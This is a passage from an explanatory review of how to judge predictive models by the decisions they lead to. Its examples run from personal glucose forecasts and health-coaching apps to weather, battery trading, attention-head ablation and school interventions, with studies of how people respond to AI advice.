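The gain per recommendation keeps rising as the app gives fewer of them, so a developer who reports results only for evenings with advice can improve those results by having the app advise less often. Regret over all evenings falls and then rises as the bar rises, and is lowest at a bar of 15, where the shrunken estimate equals the switching cost. The typical-error rule does almost as well here, but only because its bar happens to be close to 15. With a switching cost of 1, the best bar would be 3.

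Conformal prediction uses past errors to set the margin around a forecast, without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. Suppose a developer has 99 past forecasts of dinners like Ruth's, along with the true peaks. The 90th smallest error is 16 mg/dL, so each new forecast gets an interval of 16 mg/dL on either side. If the new dinner resembles the past ones, the interval contains the true peak at least 90% of the time. Forecasts of 150 for the stew, 160 for the rice and 199 for a frozen pizza become 134 to 166, 144 to 176 and 183 to 215. The pizza's interval lies entirely above the stew's, so the app can rule out the pizza. The stew and rice intervals overlap, so the app can offer Ruth both without choosing between them.

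The 90% is an average over all cases, and coverage can be much worse in difficult ones, such as the hour after a bolus. It also applies to each interval separately, so the chance that all three contain their true values could be as low as 70%. Because the intervals don't account for errors that the forecasts share, they are often wider than a comparison needs. An interval for the difference would be better, but building one requires past errors in predicted differences, which researchers can observe only in simulators or experiments. Forecast errors for the dinners people chose may differ from those for the dinners they avoided.

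An app that abstains should ideally tell the user what would help. In *Uncertainty-Aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend an action only when every plausible value of its effect has the same sign. When the range includes both signs, they separate the uncertainty that more records of the same kind could remove from the uncertainty that they probably could not. Suppose the range for the effect of Ruth's evening walk is −30 to 20 mg/dL, and more logging could narrow it only to −25 to 10. Another year of logs wouldn't settle the matter, because she may have unrecorded reasons for walking. She should instead toss a coin to decide when to walk, so that those reasons don't affect the comparison. If more logging could narrow the range to −25 to −5, it might be enough. The method needs someone to supply a correct diagram of which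 variables influence which.

*What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) makes a similar distinction for audits that check whether an AI system treats groups of people differently. Its rule uses the evidence to choose one of four responses: fix the system, collect more data, monitor it or do nothing. In simulations, the rule lowered the average loss from decisions by 19.2% compared with acting only on the size of the gap between groups.

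### Early advice for new users

New users have little data, and an app that waits for certainty may lose them before it gives any advice. *Progressive Bayesian Confidence Architectures for Cold-Start Personal Health Analytics* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes releasing findings in three tiers. A "clue" needs a 70% probability that an association has a particular direction, so Ruth's stew, at 76%, would be a clue. A "pattern" needs 85% and an estimate that has stayed stable, typically over a week. A "correlation" needs a 95% interval that excludes zero.

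Chakraborty tested the tiers on simulated diaries of mood, coffee, exercise and sleep. The first clues about three real associations appeared after 5.3 days on average, compared with 31.7 days for an ordinary significance test. Much of that speed comes from the low threshold for a first clue. When a factor has no effect and the app starts with almost no prior information, it will still give one direction a probability above 70% about 60% of the time.

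The published false-discovery rate of 5.9% is based on one false finding among 17, but the findings described total only six, which would make the rate 17%. The simulated effects were large, at 1.5 to 2.1 times the day-to-day noise, and real effects are likely to take longer to detect.

The tiers could still be useful if the advice matches the confidence. A clue might justify skipping coffee for a few days to see what happens, because that is easy to do and to reverse, but it would be a poor reason to change an insulin dose. Even the top tier establishes only an association, and the apparent link between Ruth's walks and higher glucose would eventually reach that tier.

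### A personalisation study that bought no labels

*HB-PVI* (Olayinka, 2026), a wearable-sensor study, combined a rule for acting, a penalty for gathering information and a default. It used recordings from 47 people who carried phones on the wrist and in a pocket during everyday activities. A general model, trained on other people, recognised the activities with an average F1 score of 0.904. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses activities or detects ones that didn't happen.

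Olayinka then tried four ways of personalising the model with one to ten labelled recordings from each person. The adapter method trains a small added component, the head method retrains the final layer, and a third method does both. The prototype method adjusts predictions by comparing a recording with typical examples. A separate model forecast how much each person would gain from personalisation.

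| Method | Average gain in F1 with ten labels | MAE of the forecast gain | People who gained more than 0.01 | People who lost more than 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | +0.00198 | 0.00565 | 10.6% | 4.3% |
| Head | +0.00037 | 0.00958 | 19.1% | 10.6% |
| Adapter and head | −0.00449 | 0.01396 | 21.3% | 25.5% |
| Prototype | −0.00272 | 0.00325 | 0% | 6.4% |

Although an MAE of 0.00325 is small, the average error was larger than the average gain or loss for all four methods. The forecasts also did not help identify the people whom personalisation would harm. Olayinka compared the forecast probabilities of harm with a trivial forecast that gave everyone the method's overall rate of harm. The trivial forecast had a lower, and therefore better, Brier score for every method, including 0.229 against the model's 0.269 for the adapter and 0.165 against 0.234 for the prototype method.

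The system would personalise only if a person had at least a 90% chance of gaining more than 0.01 and at most a 10% chance of losing anything. It also applied a penalty of 0.001 for each label, 0.0005 for computation and 0.01 whenever personalisation made a person's results worse. With these penalties, giving everyone the adapter with ten labels produced an average net loss of 0.0113, since the penalty for the labels alone was five times the average gain. The system calculated at every step that one more label had a value of exactly zero, and it kept the general model for all 47 people.

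The zero is partly a result of the rule, because information has no value when no possible result would change the choice, and a single label could hardly make anyone 90% sure of a gain that few people got. The calculation considered only one label at a time, so it could miss cases where several labels together would be worth collecting, as Ruth's sixteen evenings were. The label prices are also assumptions. When labels were free, the system's policy was the best available in only 61% of the settings Olayinka tried. An earlier study of the same 47 people started from a weaker general model, and six labels per person raised its average F1 from 0.880 to 0.926. Olayinka cautions that the two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a weaker general model would leave more for personalisation to improve.

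## Evidence from weather, batteries, AI interpretability and schools

A health predictor may lead to a bad choice because of the score a developer used to select it, or because its training data left out the actions people didn't take. Weather and electricity prices let researchers study the score alone. A farmer who covers a crop doesn't change that night's temperature, so one thermometer reading is enough to calculate the cost of both covering the crop and leaving it bare.

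### Frost, heat and wind

Raeth and Ludwig compared two systems that forecast the weather up to 15 days ahead. IFS ENS, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, solves physical equations. ArchesWeatherGen, or Arches, is a machine-learning model trained on past weather. For each forecast in 2021, each system produced 50 possible versions of the weather. Simulated users in Europe chose the action with the lowest average cost across the 50 versions, then incurred the cost of that action in the actual weather.

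In the frost task, a grower decides whether to protect plants that die at or below a threshold temperature θ and are safe from θ + 3 °C upwards. Let x be 0 at θ, 1 at θ + 3 and in proportion between them. The costs are

without protection: 10 × r × (1 − x)

with protection: 10 × (1 − r) × x

where r, between 0 and 1, is the weight on missing a frost. The two costs are equal when x = r. For a grower with θ = 0 and r = 0.7, the choice flips at 2.1 °C. It makes no difference to this grower whether the forecast is 8 or 12 °C, but a lot depends on whether it is 1 or 3.

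The heat task has the same form, with danger temperatures from 30 to 38 °C. In the wind task, a power company either promises to deliver a share of its capacity, from 10% to 100%, or switches its turbines off. It earns more by promising more, but pays a penalty if it falls short.

The usual overall measure for forecasts that give a range of outcomes is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends absolute error to these forecasts.

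| Decision | CRPS | User's cost with Arches, compared with IFS ENS |
|---|---|---|
| Frost, hardy plants (low θ), 15 days ahead | about equal | up to 15% lower |
| Frost, sensitive plants (high θ), 15 days ahead | about equal | up to 11% higher |
| Heat, high danger temperatures, 10 days ahead | about equal | up to 9% lower |
| Wind power, 1 day ahead | Arches slightly worse | slightly lower |

The better system for frost therefore depends on the plant. The cost gap, which measures decision calibration, showed the same reversal. It was up to 19% smaller with Arches for hardy plants and up to 15% larger for sensitive ones. A general warm or cold bias in the forecasts probably doesn't explain this, because the differences remained when both kinds of mistake cost the same.

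The wind results were closer. Raeth and Ludwig suspect this is because the company's choice, like CRPS, depends on the whole range of wind speeds. They also point out that choosing a system by CRPS means accepting the costs of a particular imaginary user. If a real user's costs are similar, CRPS is a reasonable guide.

Raeth and Ludwig found no published cost functions for decisions like these, so they wrote plausible ones. They also checked each system against a different record of observed weather, which may explain some of the differences. The results are good evidence that rankings can change with the decision, but weaker evidence about which system a particular grower should use.

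A simpler step is to forecast the quantity that people plan around. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) tested how well AI models predict the start of the Indian monsoon, using an onset index relevant to farming. The work informed a government-led programme that sent forecasts to 38 million farmers in 2025. Those forecasts captured an unusual pause of several weeks in the monsoon's advance. This test is closer to what farmers need than an average over many weather variables, but it still scores the forecast, not the planting decisions that follow.

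### Batteries

A battery makes money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. *When Forecast Accuracy Fails* (Falezza, 2026) simulated a 10-megawatt battery on the German intraday market, where companies trade electricity until shortly before delivery. Every 15 minutes, a program used forecasts of the day's remaining prices to decide whether to charge or discharge. Falezza then divided the program's revenue by what it would have earned with perfect forecasts.

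In 24,000 simulations, the program received artificial forecasts, which Falezza made by mixing the true prices with random noise. Adding more noise lowered a forecast's Kendall's tau, which measures how well it ordered the day's prices. Up to a tau of 0.70, each increase of 0.15 added about 22 percentage points to the share of attainable revenue the program earned. The gains then levelled off, and beyond a tau of about 0.85 to 0.95, the program earned at least 97% of the attainable revenue, although the forecast prices were still noticeably wrong.

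Falezza also tested four practical forecasts on prices from 2023 to 2025:

| Forecast | MAE (€ per megawatt-hour) | Tau | Share of attainable revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning for 8 hours, then day-ahead prices | 1.30 | 0.948 | 99.7% |
| Based on day-ahead auction prices | 2.22 | 0.928 | 99.5% |
| Machine learning only | 2.75 | 0.918 | 99.2% |
| Persistence (yesterday's prices) | 30.1 | 0.000 | 32.8% |

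These forecasts rank in the same order by MAE and by revenue, with persistence last on both, so an operator who chose by MAE would have chosen correctly. But MAE is a poor guide to how much an improvement is worth. Cutting it from 2.75 to 1.30 added only half a percentage point of revenue, which Falezza puts at less than €9 a day for a battery earning about €1,750.

The threshold depends on how the artificial forecasts are made. Mixing prices with noise flattens their peaks and troughs, so the program trades more cautiously and loses less when the order is wrong. With forecasts that kept the full swings in price, the threshold rose to between 0.95 and 0.99.

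Falezza argues that the program needs little more than the order of the prices. This can't be exactly true, because the simulated battery loses about 10% of its energy each time it charges and discharges. If it buys a megawatt-hour at €40 and sells what is left at €42, it gets back €37.90 and loses €2.10. A forecast of €20 and €80 for those hours would get the order right but still recommend this losing trade. As with Ruth's rice and stew, the size of the difference matters when acting has a downside.

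Electricity price forecasts can also become more accurate without becoming more profitable. *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) describes a model, ARHNN, that had the lowest RMSE in nearly every year and dataset but did no better than its rivals on any economic measure. On data from the EPEX exchange, reductions in error seemed unrelated to gains in profit per trade. In the Iberian and New England markets the relationship was clearer, and only the methods with the lowest RMSE improved on the benchmark's economic results.

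### Choosing which parts of an AI model to switch off

Interpretability researchers study how the internal parts of an AI model produce its behaviour, and increasingly use what they learn to decide which parts to change. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) tested whether better estimates of the effects of these changes lead to better choices.

One experiment used GPT-2-small, an early language model. The model should continue with "Bob" when given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a book to someone. Thirteen of its attention heads, components that carry information between words, affect its preference for "Bob" over "Alice". The task was to choose a set of heads to switch off so that this preference weakened by a target of 0.5, 1 or 1.5 logits, the units of the model's raw scores. The same chosen set was then switched off for every test sentence.

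Erramilli measured the effects of 160 sets of heads, fitted predictors to the results, and used the predictors to choose from menus of 32 new sets. The simplest predictor added up a separate effect for each head. Another counted how many heads came from each of three known groups, and a third also allowed for interactions between the groups.

| Predictor | MAE of predicted average effect | Gap between chosen set's average and target | Extra loss from variation between sentences | Total loss |
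|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate heads | 0.486 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 1.02 |
| Group counts | 0.473 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 1.04 |
| Group counts with interactions | 0.395 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 1.02 |

The predictor with interactions reduced MAE by 18.8% compared with separate heads and by 16.7% compared with group counts. But it reduced the loss from the chosen sets by only 0.10% and 2.34%, and these two smaller reductions could easily be due to chance.

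This is because the loss measures the error on each sentence, while the predictors estimated an average over sentences. If the target is to weaken the preference by 1, a set that does so every time has no error, while a set that alternates between 0 and 2 has the same average but is off by 1 every time. Even someone who knew the true average for every set would have picked the best one in only 3 of 30 cases. Similarly, a forecast of Owen's average glucose can fail to show the risk of an insulin dose.

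Erramilli then trained a predictor on the loss itself, using the same measurements. In a follow-up test with a target of 1 logit, its choices had a loss of 0.891, compared with 1.093 for a predictor of average effects. Switching nothing off always misses by exactly the target, which gave a loss of 1.000, so following the predictor of average effects was worse than doing nothing. With a target of 0.5, the loss predictor again beat the predictor of average effects, but its loss was 46.2% higher than the loss from doing nothing. A test that left out the option of doing nothing would have made both predictors look useful.

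On a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, directly predicting the loss reduced it by 8.9% overall, but there was no clear difference at the largest target. Both experiments used narrow sets of sentences, and Erramilli chose the 1-logit target after a pilot suggested it would favour the loss predictor.

### Who should get help at school

Schools and colleges with limited support often give it to the students a model rates as most likely to fail. As with Owen's tablets, the students at highest risk may not be the ones who would benefit most from help.

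Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, measured the difference with a randomised trial at community colleges in New York. In 2017, half of 25,167 students received extra texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for federal financial aid. On-time applications rose from 37% to 43%. Because chance had decided who got the reminders, the researchers could estimate what would have happened if the colleges had reminded only half of the students, chosen in various ways:

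| Students who get a reminder | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| The half least likely to apply on time | less than a third |
| A random half | half |
| The half with the largest estimated benefit | about 68% (interval 60% to 77%) |
| The half chosen by the best rule | about 75% (interval 67% to 84%) |

Sending reminders to the students at highest risk worked less well than sending them to students chosen at random. The reminders did little for students who were unlikely to apply and worked best for those who were already close to applying.

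The best rule also began with each student's predicted chance of applying without a reminder, then assumed that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. If that factor is 1.35, a reminder raises a 5% chance to 6.6%, a 50% chance to 57.4% and a 95% chance to 96.2%, so students in the middle gain the most. This prediction was useful once the trial had shown how the benefit of a reminder depended on it. The simple rule beat a flexible machine-learning method that estimated each student's benefit from their records, because the differences in benefit were small and hard to measure. The benefit of more intensive help might follow a different pattern.

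An accurate warning may also do little by itself. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System rated middle school students by their chance of graduating from high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that nearly 97% of students rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those rated high-risk. The paper also tested whether the ratings helped by comparing students just above and just below the cutoff for a higher-risk rating, who should otherwise have been similar. The higher-risk rating raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 5%, but the interval ran from −2% to 12%, so it may have had no effect.

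It is hard to know whether the ratings or the help fell short. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what help the students received.

Even a perfect prediction of failure may not identify the right kind of help. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) describes a college where a student may drop out because of long hours at a job, which financial aid would solve, or gaps in calculus, which tutoring would solve. Suppose each problem independently affects a quarter of students, and either one is enough to make a student leave. Of 16 students, nine have neither problem, three have only the job problem, three have only the calculus problem and one has both. A perfect forecast flags the seven students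 with at least one problem. If the college gives financial aid to all seven, three will stay.

If the college asks students only about their jobs, it predicts dropout less well, because it misses the three students who only have gaps in calculus. But it identifies four students with heavy workloads, and giving them financial aid keeps the same three students enrolled as giving aid to all seven students flagged by the perfect forecast. If keeping a student is worth 1 and aid costs 0.5, the survey gives a net benefit of 3 − 4 × 0.5 = 1, while acting on the perfect forecast gives 3 − 7 × 0.5 = −0.5. Liu and colleagues prove that, in models like this one, predicting the outcome is the best basis for action only if a single action would work for everyone.

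### From these settings to one person's health

The weather and interpretability results show that the choice of score can matter even when researchers know what every action would have led to. Better data on the dinners Ruth didn't eat would therefore not be enough if her app's developer kept selecting models by average error. In most other respects, her situation is harder than the ones in those studies.

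| Decision | How often | Value of each outcome | Result of the action not taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery trade | every 15 minutes | known in euros | calculated from market prices |
| Frost protection | on cold nights | the grower can estimate it | calculated from the temperature |
| Switching off attention heads | as often as researchers like | set by the researcher | measured by running the model again |
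| College reminder | once a year per student | one more application on time | estimated for groups, from a trial |
| Ruth's dinner | once an evening | depends on her tastes and goals | unknown |

Mistakes in battery trading are small and largely average out over thousands of trades, so average regret is a good summary for a battery's operator. It is a poor one for Owen, who could be seriously harmed by a single severe low. His alarms are more like the frost task, because he also has to weigh a missed event against needless protection. But once he has eaten his tablets, he can't check whether the predicted low would have happened, while the grower can always check the forecast afterwards.

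The battery threshold, a tau of 0.85, doesn't carry over either. With only four dinners, one pair in the wrong order lowers tau below that, so only a perfect order would pass.

The reminder trial may be the most useful model for health apps. The New York researchers had data on thousands of students and still got better results from a simple rule than from a flexible estimate of each student's benefit. Ruth's few dozen evenings would support an even less detailed estimate. A developer could instead test a change in diet in a trial across many users, then check whether the benefit depends on something the app already predicts well, such as a person's usual peak after rice. The benefit might be largest for people with the highest peaks, or for those in the middle, as it was with the reminders.

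## Whether people choose better with the prediction

The reminder trial in New York recorded what students did after they received the texts. Most evaluations of health predictors don't check what people do after they see a prediction. Regret, net benefit and the other measures are calculated as if Ruth cooks whichever dinner has the best forecast and cares only about a lower peak.

Suppose the lentil stew would lower her peak by 15 mg/dL every evening, and that without the app she cooks it on 30% of evenings. An app that always recommended the stew would have a regret of zero. If she always followed its advice, her average peak would fall by 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 mg/dL. If the advice led her to cook the stew on only 40% of evenings, her average peak would fall by 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 mg/dL.

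Researchers call advice actionable based on three kinds of evidence. Experts, or an AI model in their place, may have rated it clear and easy to follow. A developer may have calculated that following it improves a predicted or simulated outcome, as Namazi and Shakeri did for insulin plans. Or people who received it may have then made different choices or had better glucose levels. Ruth's app could do perfectly on the ratings and the calculation even if she kept eating rice every night.

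### Advice that raters like

Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google Research, built a coaching system that gives people a "health age", which is their real age adjusted for resting heart rate, daily steps, sleep and minutes of active exercise. A model trained on the wearable records of about 97,000 people forecasts how a user's measurements would change over 12 weeks if they walked, slept or exercised more, and a language model turns the best options into a written plan. For comparison, the same language model wrote each user a second plan from their wearable history alone.

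The largest test covered 2,613 pairs of plans, all written and judged by the same AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. It scored 12 qualities from 1 to 5, including how specific the actions were and how much they were likely to improve health, and it preferred the plans based on forecasts. But the researchers had included the forecasts in the judge's reference facts and told it to accept clearly framed projections as legitimate. A plan might therefore have lost few or no points even if its forecast showed walking having the opposite of its real effect.

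Five lifestyle coaches also compared the plans for 49 people without knowing which was which. They preferred the forecast-based plan in 71.4% of comparisons, and in 71.0% they thought people would be more likely to stick to it. The widest gap was on whether a plan contrasted the benefits of changing with the likely result of carrying on. Coaches agreed that the forecast-based plans did so in 73.5% of ratings, compared with 5.7% for the others. This is to be expected, because the language model had numbers for both futures only when it wrote the forecast-based plans.

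Five clinicians checked safety. They judged the exercise intensity safe in 99.2% of ratings of the forecast-based plans and 97.6% of the others, a difference that could be chance. They also noticed that some plans promised high-risk people a health age four or five years lower within 12 weeks, which they thought too optimistic. Part of any such promise comes from the way the score is built. Up to 9,000 steps a day, each extra 1,000 steps changes the health age by

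0.4773 × ln(0.88) ÷ 0.1 = −0.61 years

Someone who goes from 5,000 steps to 8,000 therefore becomes 1.8 years "younger" even if their heart rate, sleep and active minutes stay the same. The 0.88 comes from published data on steps and diabetes, and the other numbers are scaling constants. Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues describe their projections as observational associations and call for randomised trials.

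In another Google study, actionability was one of the ratings. Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*, asked whether an answer to a health question was "able to be followed, with clear guidance and next steps". They matched 2,257 questions with real, anonymous health records. Gemini 3.0 Flash answered each question with no record, with a summary of the person's conditions and medications, or with the full clinical notes. An AI judge rated all the answers and clinicians rated a subset of 95, and both could see the full record. These are the average scores for that subset, on a scale from −1 to 1:

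| Information the model had | Actionability, clinicians | Actionability, AI judge | Helpfulness, clinicians | Helpfulness, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Summary | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Full notes | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

The clinicians and the AI judge both preferred answers that drew on the record, but the AI judge rated the gain in actionability about three times as large as the clinicians did. It also rated the full notes as more helpful than the summary, while the clinicians saw no real difference.

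Advice can be clear and easy to carry out but still wrong. The AI judge flagged mistakes about time, such as treating a discontinued drug as current, in 2.79% of answers based on the summary and 5.74% of answers based on full notes. One question was about mammogram results that weren't in the summary, and the model made some up.

Raters can catch advice that is dangerous, confusing or at odds with a person's record, and developers should fix those faults before anyone follows it. But raters can't see what Ruth's glucose would have been after the other dinner. A coach who expects people to stick to a plan is also making a forecast, and nobody has checked it against what people did. In *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had medical students rate sleep advice. The students gave it an average of 4.99 out of 5 for safety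 and 4.06 for overall quality, but the researchers didn't measure whether anyone slept better.

### Two meals and an AI suggestion

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, observed choices directly. They asked 108 people 20 questions each about which of two meals was better for managing blood sugar. For each question, participants chose alone, then with an AI suggestion, and then with the suggestion and one of six kinds of extra help, such as an explanation. The table shows how their answers changed once they saw the suggestion:

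| Participant's answer | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 1,131 | 109 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 62 | 94 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 200 | 19 |
| Wrong before and after | 281 | 264 |

The AI was right 77.5% of the time. Participants were right 64.6% of the time on their own and 67.5% after seeing its suggestion, so the AI alone was ten percentage points more accurate than people using it.

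Too much trust explains only part of this. Participants gave up a correct choice 46% of the time when the AI suggested the wrong meal, and accepted the AI's correction 42% of the time when their own choice was wrong. These rates are so close that participants seem to have had little idea when to follow the AI's suggestion.

People's accuracy rose by 8.2 points on questions where the AI was right and fell by 15.4 points where it was wrong. If people kept responding this way, an AI that was right less than about 65% of the time would make their choices worse. Someone who hears only that a meal predictor "beats chance" can't tell whether it is right often enough to help.

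Showing the AI's confidence level improved accuracy (p = 0.004). The paper is inconsistent about which explanations helped, since the abstract reports an improvement from text explanations and the results section reports one from visual explanations. Asking participants to enter their own confidence made them more engaged but no more accurate (p = 0.674), and questions from the AI that prompted them to reflect didn't clearly help either (p = 0.302). Only 18 people tried each kind of help, so modest differences between the kinds could easily be due to chance. The study also had no group that answered twice without the AI, so it can't rule out that some people improved just by thinking again.

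### From a goal to a plate of food

Choosing between two meals on a screen is easier than putting together a dinner. GlucoGoalie, a phone app for people with type 2 diabetes, finds patterns in a person's own meals and glucose readings and turns them into goals. For example, a goal might be to cut carbohydrate at lunch to two "choices" of 15 grams each. Mitchell (2021) tested goals like these in a controlled study and analysed the results from 15 people in *Enabling Automated, Conversational Health Coaching with Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*.

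Participants picked the meal that fitted the goal 89% of the time when both meals had nutrition labels. They picked it 49% of the time, no better than guessing, when they had only a photograph and a description of each meal. They also assembled meals from cut-out pictures of food, first as they would normally eat and then with a goal in mind. The second meal differed from the first in the right direction 67% of the time and missed the target by an average of 0.83 carbohydrate choices, or about 12 grams. Some participants took "two choices" to mean two different foods.

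A correct prediction loses much of its value if people often act on it in the wrong direction. Suppose a change toward Ruth's goal lowers her peak by 15 mg/dL and a change away from it raises her peak by the same amount. If she gets the direction right 67% of the time, her average benefit is 0.67 × 15 − 0.33 × 15, or about 5 mg/dL, a third of what it would be if she always got it right.

Mitchell then gave the app to 20 people for four weeks. Only eight received a personalised goal. Of the other 12, seven had recorded fewer than eight meals with glucose readings before and after, four ran into a technical problem and one already had well-controlled glucose. Six of the eight people who received a personalised goal took up at least one. Three of these tried one or two goals and changed their eating in the intended direction every time. The other three tried four or more and did so for 40% to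 75% of their goals.

On a questionnaire, participants reported following a healthy diet on 5.1 days a week, up from 3.6. Their behaviour may really have changed, but the figures were self-reported, there was no comparison group, and most participants never received a personalised goal. Recording meals may have been enough to make people eat differently.

Participants also judged their meals to meet their goals more often than dietitians did. If Ruth reports a low-carbohydrate dinner that wasn't one, the app's next forecast also gets worse, because the app attributes her peak to the wrong meal.

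### Taste, effort and cost

The eight people Mitchell interviewed often chose goals whose example foods they liked. One was tired of broccoli. Others found goals hard to follow in restaurants, or ate more carbohydrate on days they exercised. Some picked goals they were already meeting, as a reminder, but recommending what people already do can't lower their glucose.

Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues build effort into their ranking of plans:

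score = projected fall in health age ÷ (1 + effort)

Effort is the squared change in steps, sleep and exercise, relative to how much each usually varies for that person. Suppose Ruth walks 5,000 steps a day with a standard deviation of 1,000. Counting only the direct effect of steps, a plan for 6,000 steps scores 0.61 ÷ 2 = 0.31 and a plan for 8,000 scores 1.83 ÷ 10 = 0.18, so the system would recommend 6,000. If her standard deviation were 2,000, the scores would be 0.49 and 0.56, and it would recommend 8,000. But her steps may vary because she works shifts, which doesn't make a long walk easier for her. The coaches who reviewed the plans also noted that wearable data leave out work schedules and caring duties.

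The simplest remedy is to ask people how much the other differences between meals matter to them. Ruth would accept a reading 10 mg/dL higher to eat rice, and on weekdays the extra time and money the stew takes might count for another 8. Subtracting these from the stew's advantage of 15 leaves −3 on a weekday and +5 at the weekend, so following the app's advice is better for her on two evenings out of seven. An evaluator who counted how often she followed it would record a failure, although she made the best choice every evening.

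### Simulated users who always respond

Herrero and colleagues simulated the users of a glucose prediction app in a digital-twin evaluation published in March 2026. An abstract on the same approach, *Evaluating Glycemic Benefits of an AI-driven Glucose Prediction App*, describes how the simulated users behaved. The researchers fitted digital twins to 20 people with type 1 diabetes and simulated 2,458 days. After an alert predicting low glucose within 30 minutes, the simulated user ate 15 grams of fast-acting carbohydrate. If the app forecast a high risk of low glucose overnight, the user ate 30 grams of slow carbohydrate at 22:30. If the two-hour forecast went above 220 mg/dL, the user took a correction bolus or brought one forward.

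| Feature in use | Time below 70 mg/dL | Time from 70 to 180 | Time above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4.2% | 70.3% | 25.3% |
| Low-glucose alert | 0.46% | 72.9% | 26.5% |
| Two-hour forecast | 4.4% | 73.5% | 22.0% |
| All three | 0.51% | 76.1% | 23.3% |

At night, the overnight feature cut time below 70 mg/dL from 5.6% to 3.8% but raised time above 180 mg/dL from 18.1% to 20.7%. For the journal version, The Medical Republic's *AI glucose prediction shows promise in diabetes care* reports an average fall of 2.9 percentage points in time below range, a rise of more than 3.6 points in time in range, and 67% fewer low-glucose alarms from the sensor. The alarm figure leaves out the app's own predictive alerts, which would add interruptions.

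The improvement in high glucose is a fair estimate of what the forecast adds, because simulated users in the baseline corrected high glucose by a similar rule, applied to the current reading instead of the forecast. The low-glucose alert had no comparable baseline. Users with the alert ate before they went low, while baseline users treated lows by standard guidelines, so some of the benefit may come from eating earlier. An ordinary alarm set at 80 mg/dL might provide part of it.

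The other assumption is that users respond to every alert with the right amount of food. If the benefit shrank in proportion to the share of alerts ignored, someone who responded to 40% of low-glucose alerts would spend about 2.7% of the time with glucose below 70, compared with 0.46% for someone who responded correctly to all of them. The abstract lists its assumptions about behaviour as a limitation, and the journal version calls for a trial in real people.

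Real users have provided some evidence. The Medical Republic describes a study of 249 adults over 8,158 nights, in which the odds of low blood sugar overnight were 20% lower on nights when people used a bedtime prediction feature. But they decided when to use it, and they may have been more careful on those nights. According to the University of Virginia's *UVA’s artificial pancreas uses ‘digital twin’ tech to improve diabetes control*, time in the target blood sugar range rose from 72% to 77% over six months, or 72 minutes a day, for people who could test changes to their insulin pump's settings on their own digital twin. The system also retuned the pump every two weeks, so the gain may not come from the testing tool alone.

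A randomised trial gives firmer evidence that such systems can help. *A digital twin-enhanced decision support system* (Builes-Montaño, Lema-Perez and colleagues) reports that people with type 1 diabetes spent more time with their glucose in range when they used one. Evidence on meal predictions tends to come from programmes that also offer other support. One programme, described by Patient Care Online (2025), did better than usual care on glucose, weight and quality of life, but it combined predictions of meal responses with coaches, nurses and doctors, and any of these could have produced the gain.

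### How a trial can change the response

How much people follow a prediction also depends on how researchers test it. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, examine a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge deciding whether to detain people before trial saw a risk score for even-numbered cases and none for odd-numbered ones. Because people like to be consistent, a judge who gets a score only half the time may settle on a routine that ignores it. Researchers usually assume, however, that seeing a score in one case doesn't affect the decision in the next.

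In the simplest version of their model, the judge follows the score only if the share of past cases with a score is above some level. If that level is 60%, a trial that shows the score in half the cases will find no effect, although the judge would follow it every time if it came with every case. Raji and Liu add that a judge might also stop following a score because the rate of "high risk" predictions is high and the judge can act on only so many, or because the judge sees predictions turn out wrong. The researcher controls all three influences by choosing how many cases get a score, where to set the threshold and which model to use.

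Ruth's case has the same problem. If her app gave advice on randomly chosen evenings, she might cook the stew on an evening without advice because the app had recommended it the night before. The difference between the two kinds of evening would then understate how much the advice helped her.

False alarms similarly make people less likely to respond, an effect clinicians call alarm fatigue. Raji and Liu cite hospital evidence that even a few bad predictions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can cause it. Alarm fatigue can change which of two alarm settings is the better choice. Suppose Mina, whose threshold for eating tablets is 5%, would have 0.4 lows a day without warnings. A sensitive setting catches 0.36 of them and causes 2.5 false alarms a day, while a quieter one catches 0.28 and causes 1.5.

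| Setting | Net benefit per day if she always responds | Share of alarms she responds to | Net benefit per day in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 0.36 − 2.5 ÷ 19 = 0.23 | 60% | 0.14 |
| Quiet | 0.28 − 1.5 ÷ 19 = 0.20 | 90% | 0.18 |

The response rates here are invented. A developer would need to measure the real ones, which can't be measured from recorded data because nobody in the records heard the alarm.

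### The comparison that would settle it

Published trials offer parts of a suitable design. In *Nurse-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Precision Management of Type 2 Diabetes* (2024), one group received daily food and exercise suggestions based on a predictive model for three months, while the other kept to its existing diet plan. *Personalized Type 2 Diabetes Management Using a Mobile Application* describes a trial in which three groups receive regular care, an app, or the app plus feedback from health professionals. Neither trial includes a group that follows a simple rule, so neither could show whether advice needs to be based on a personal prediction.

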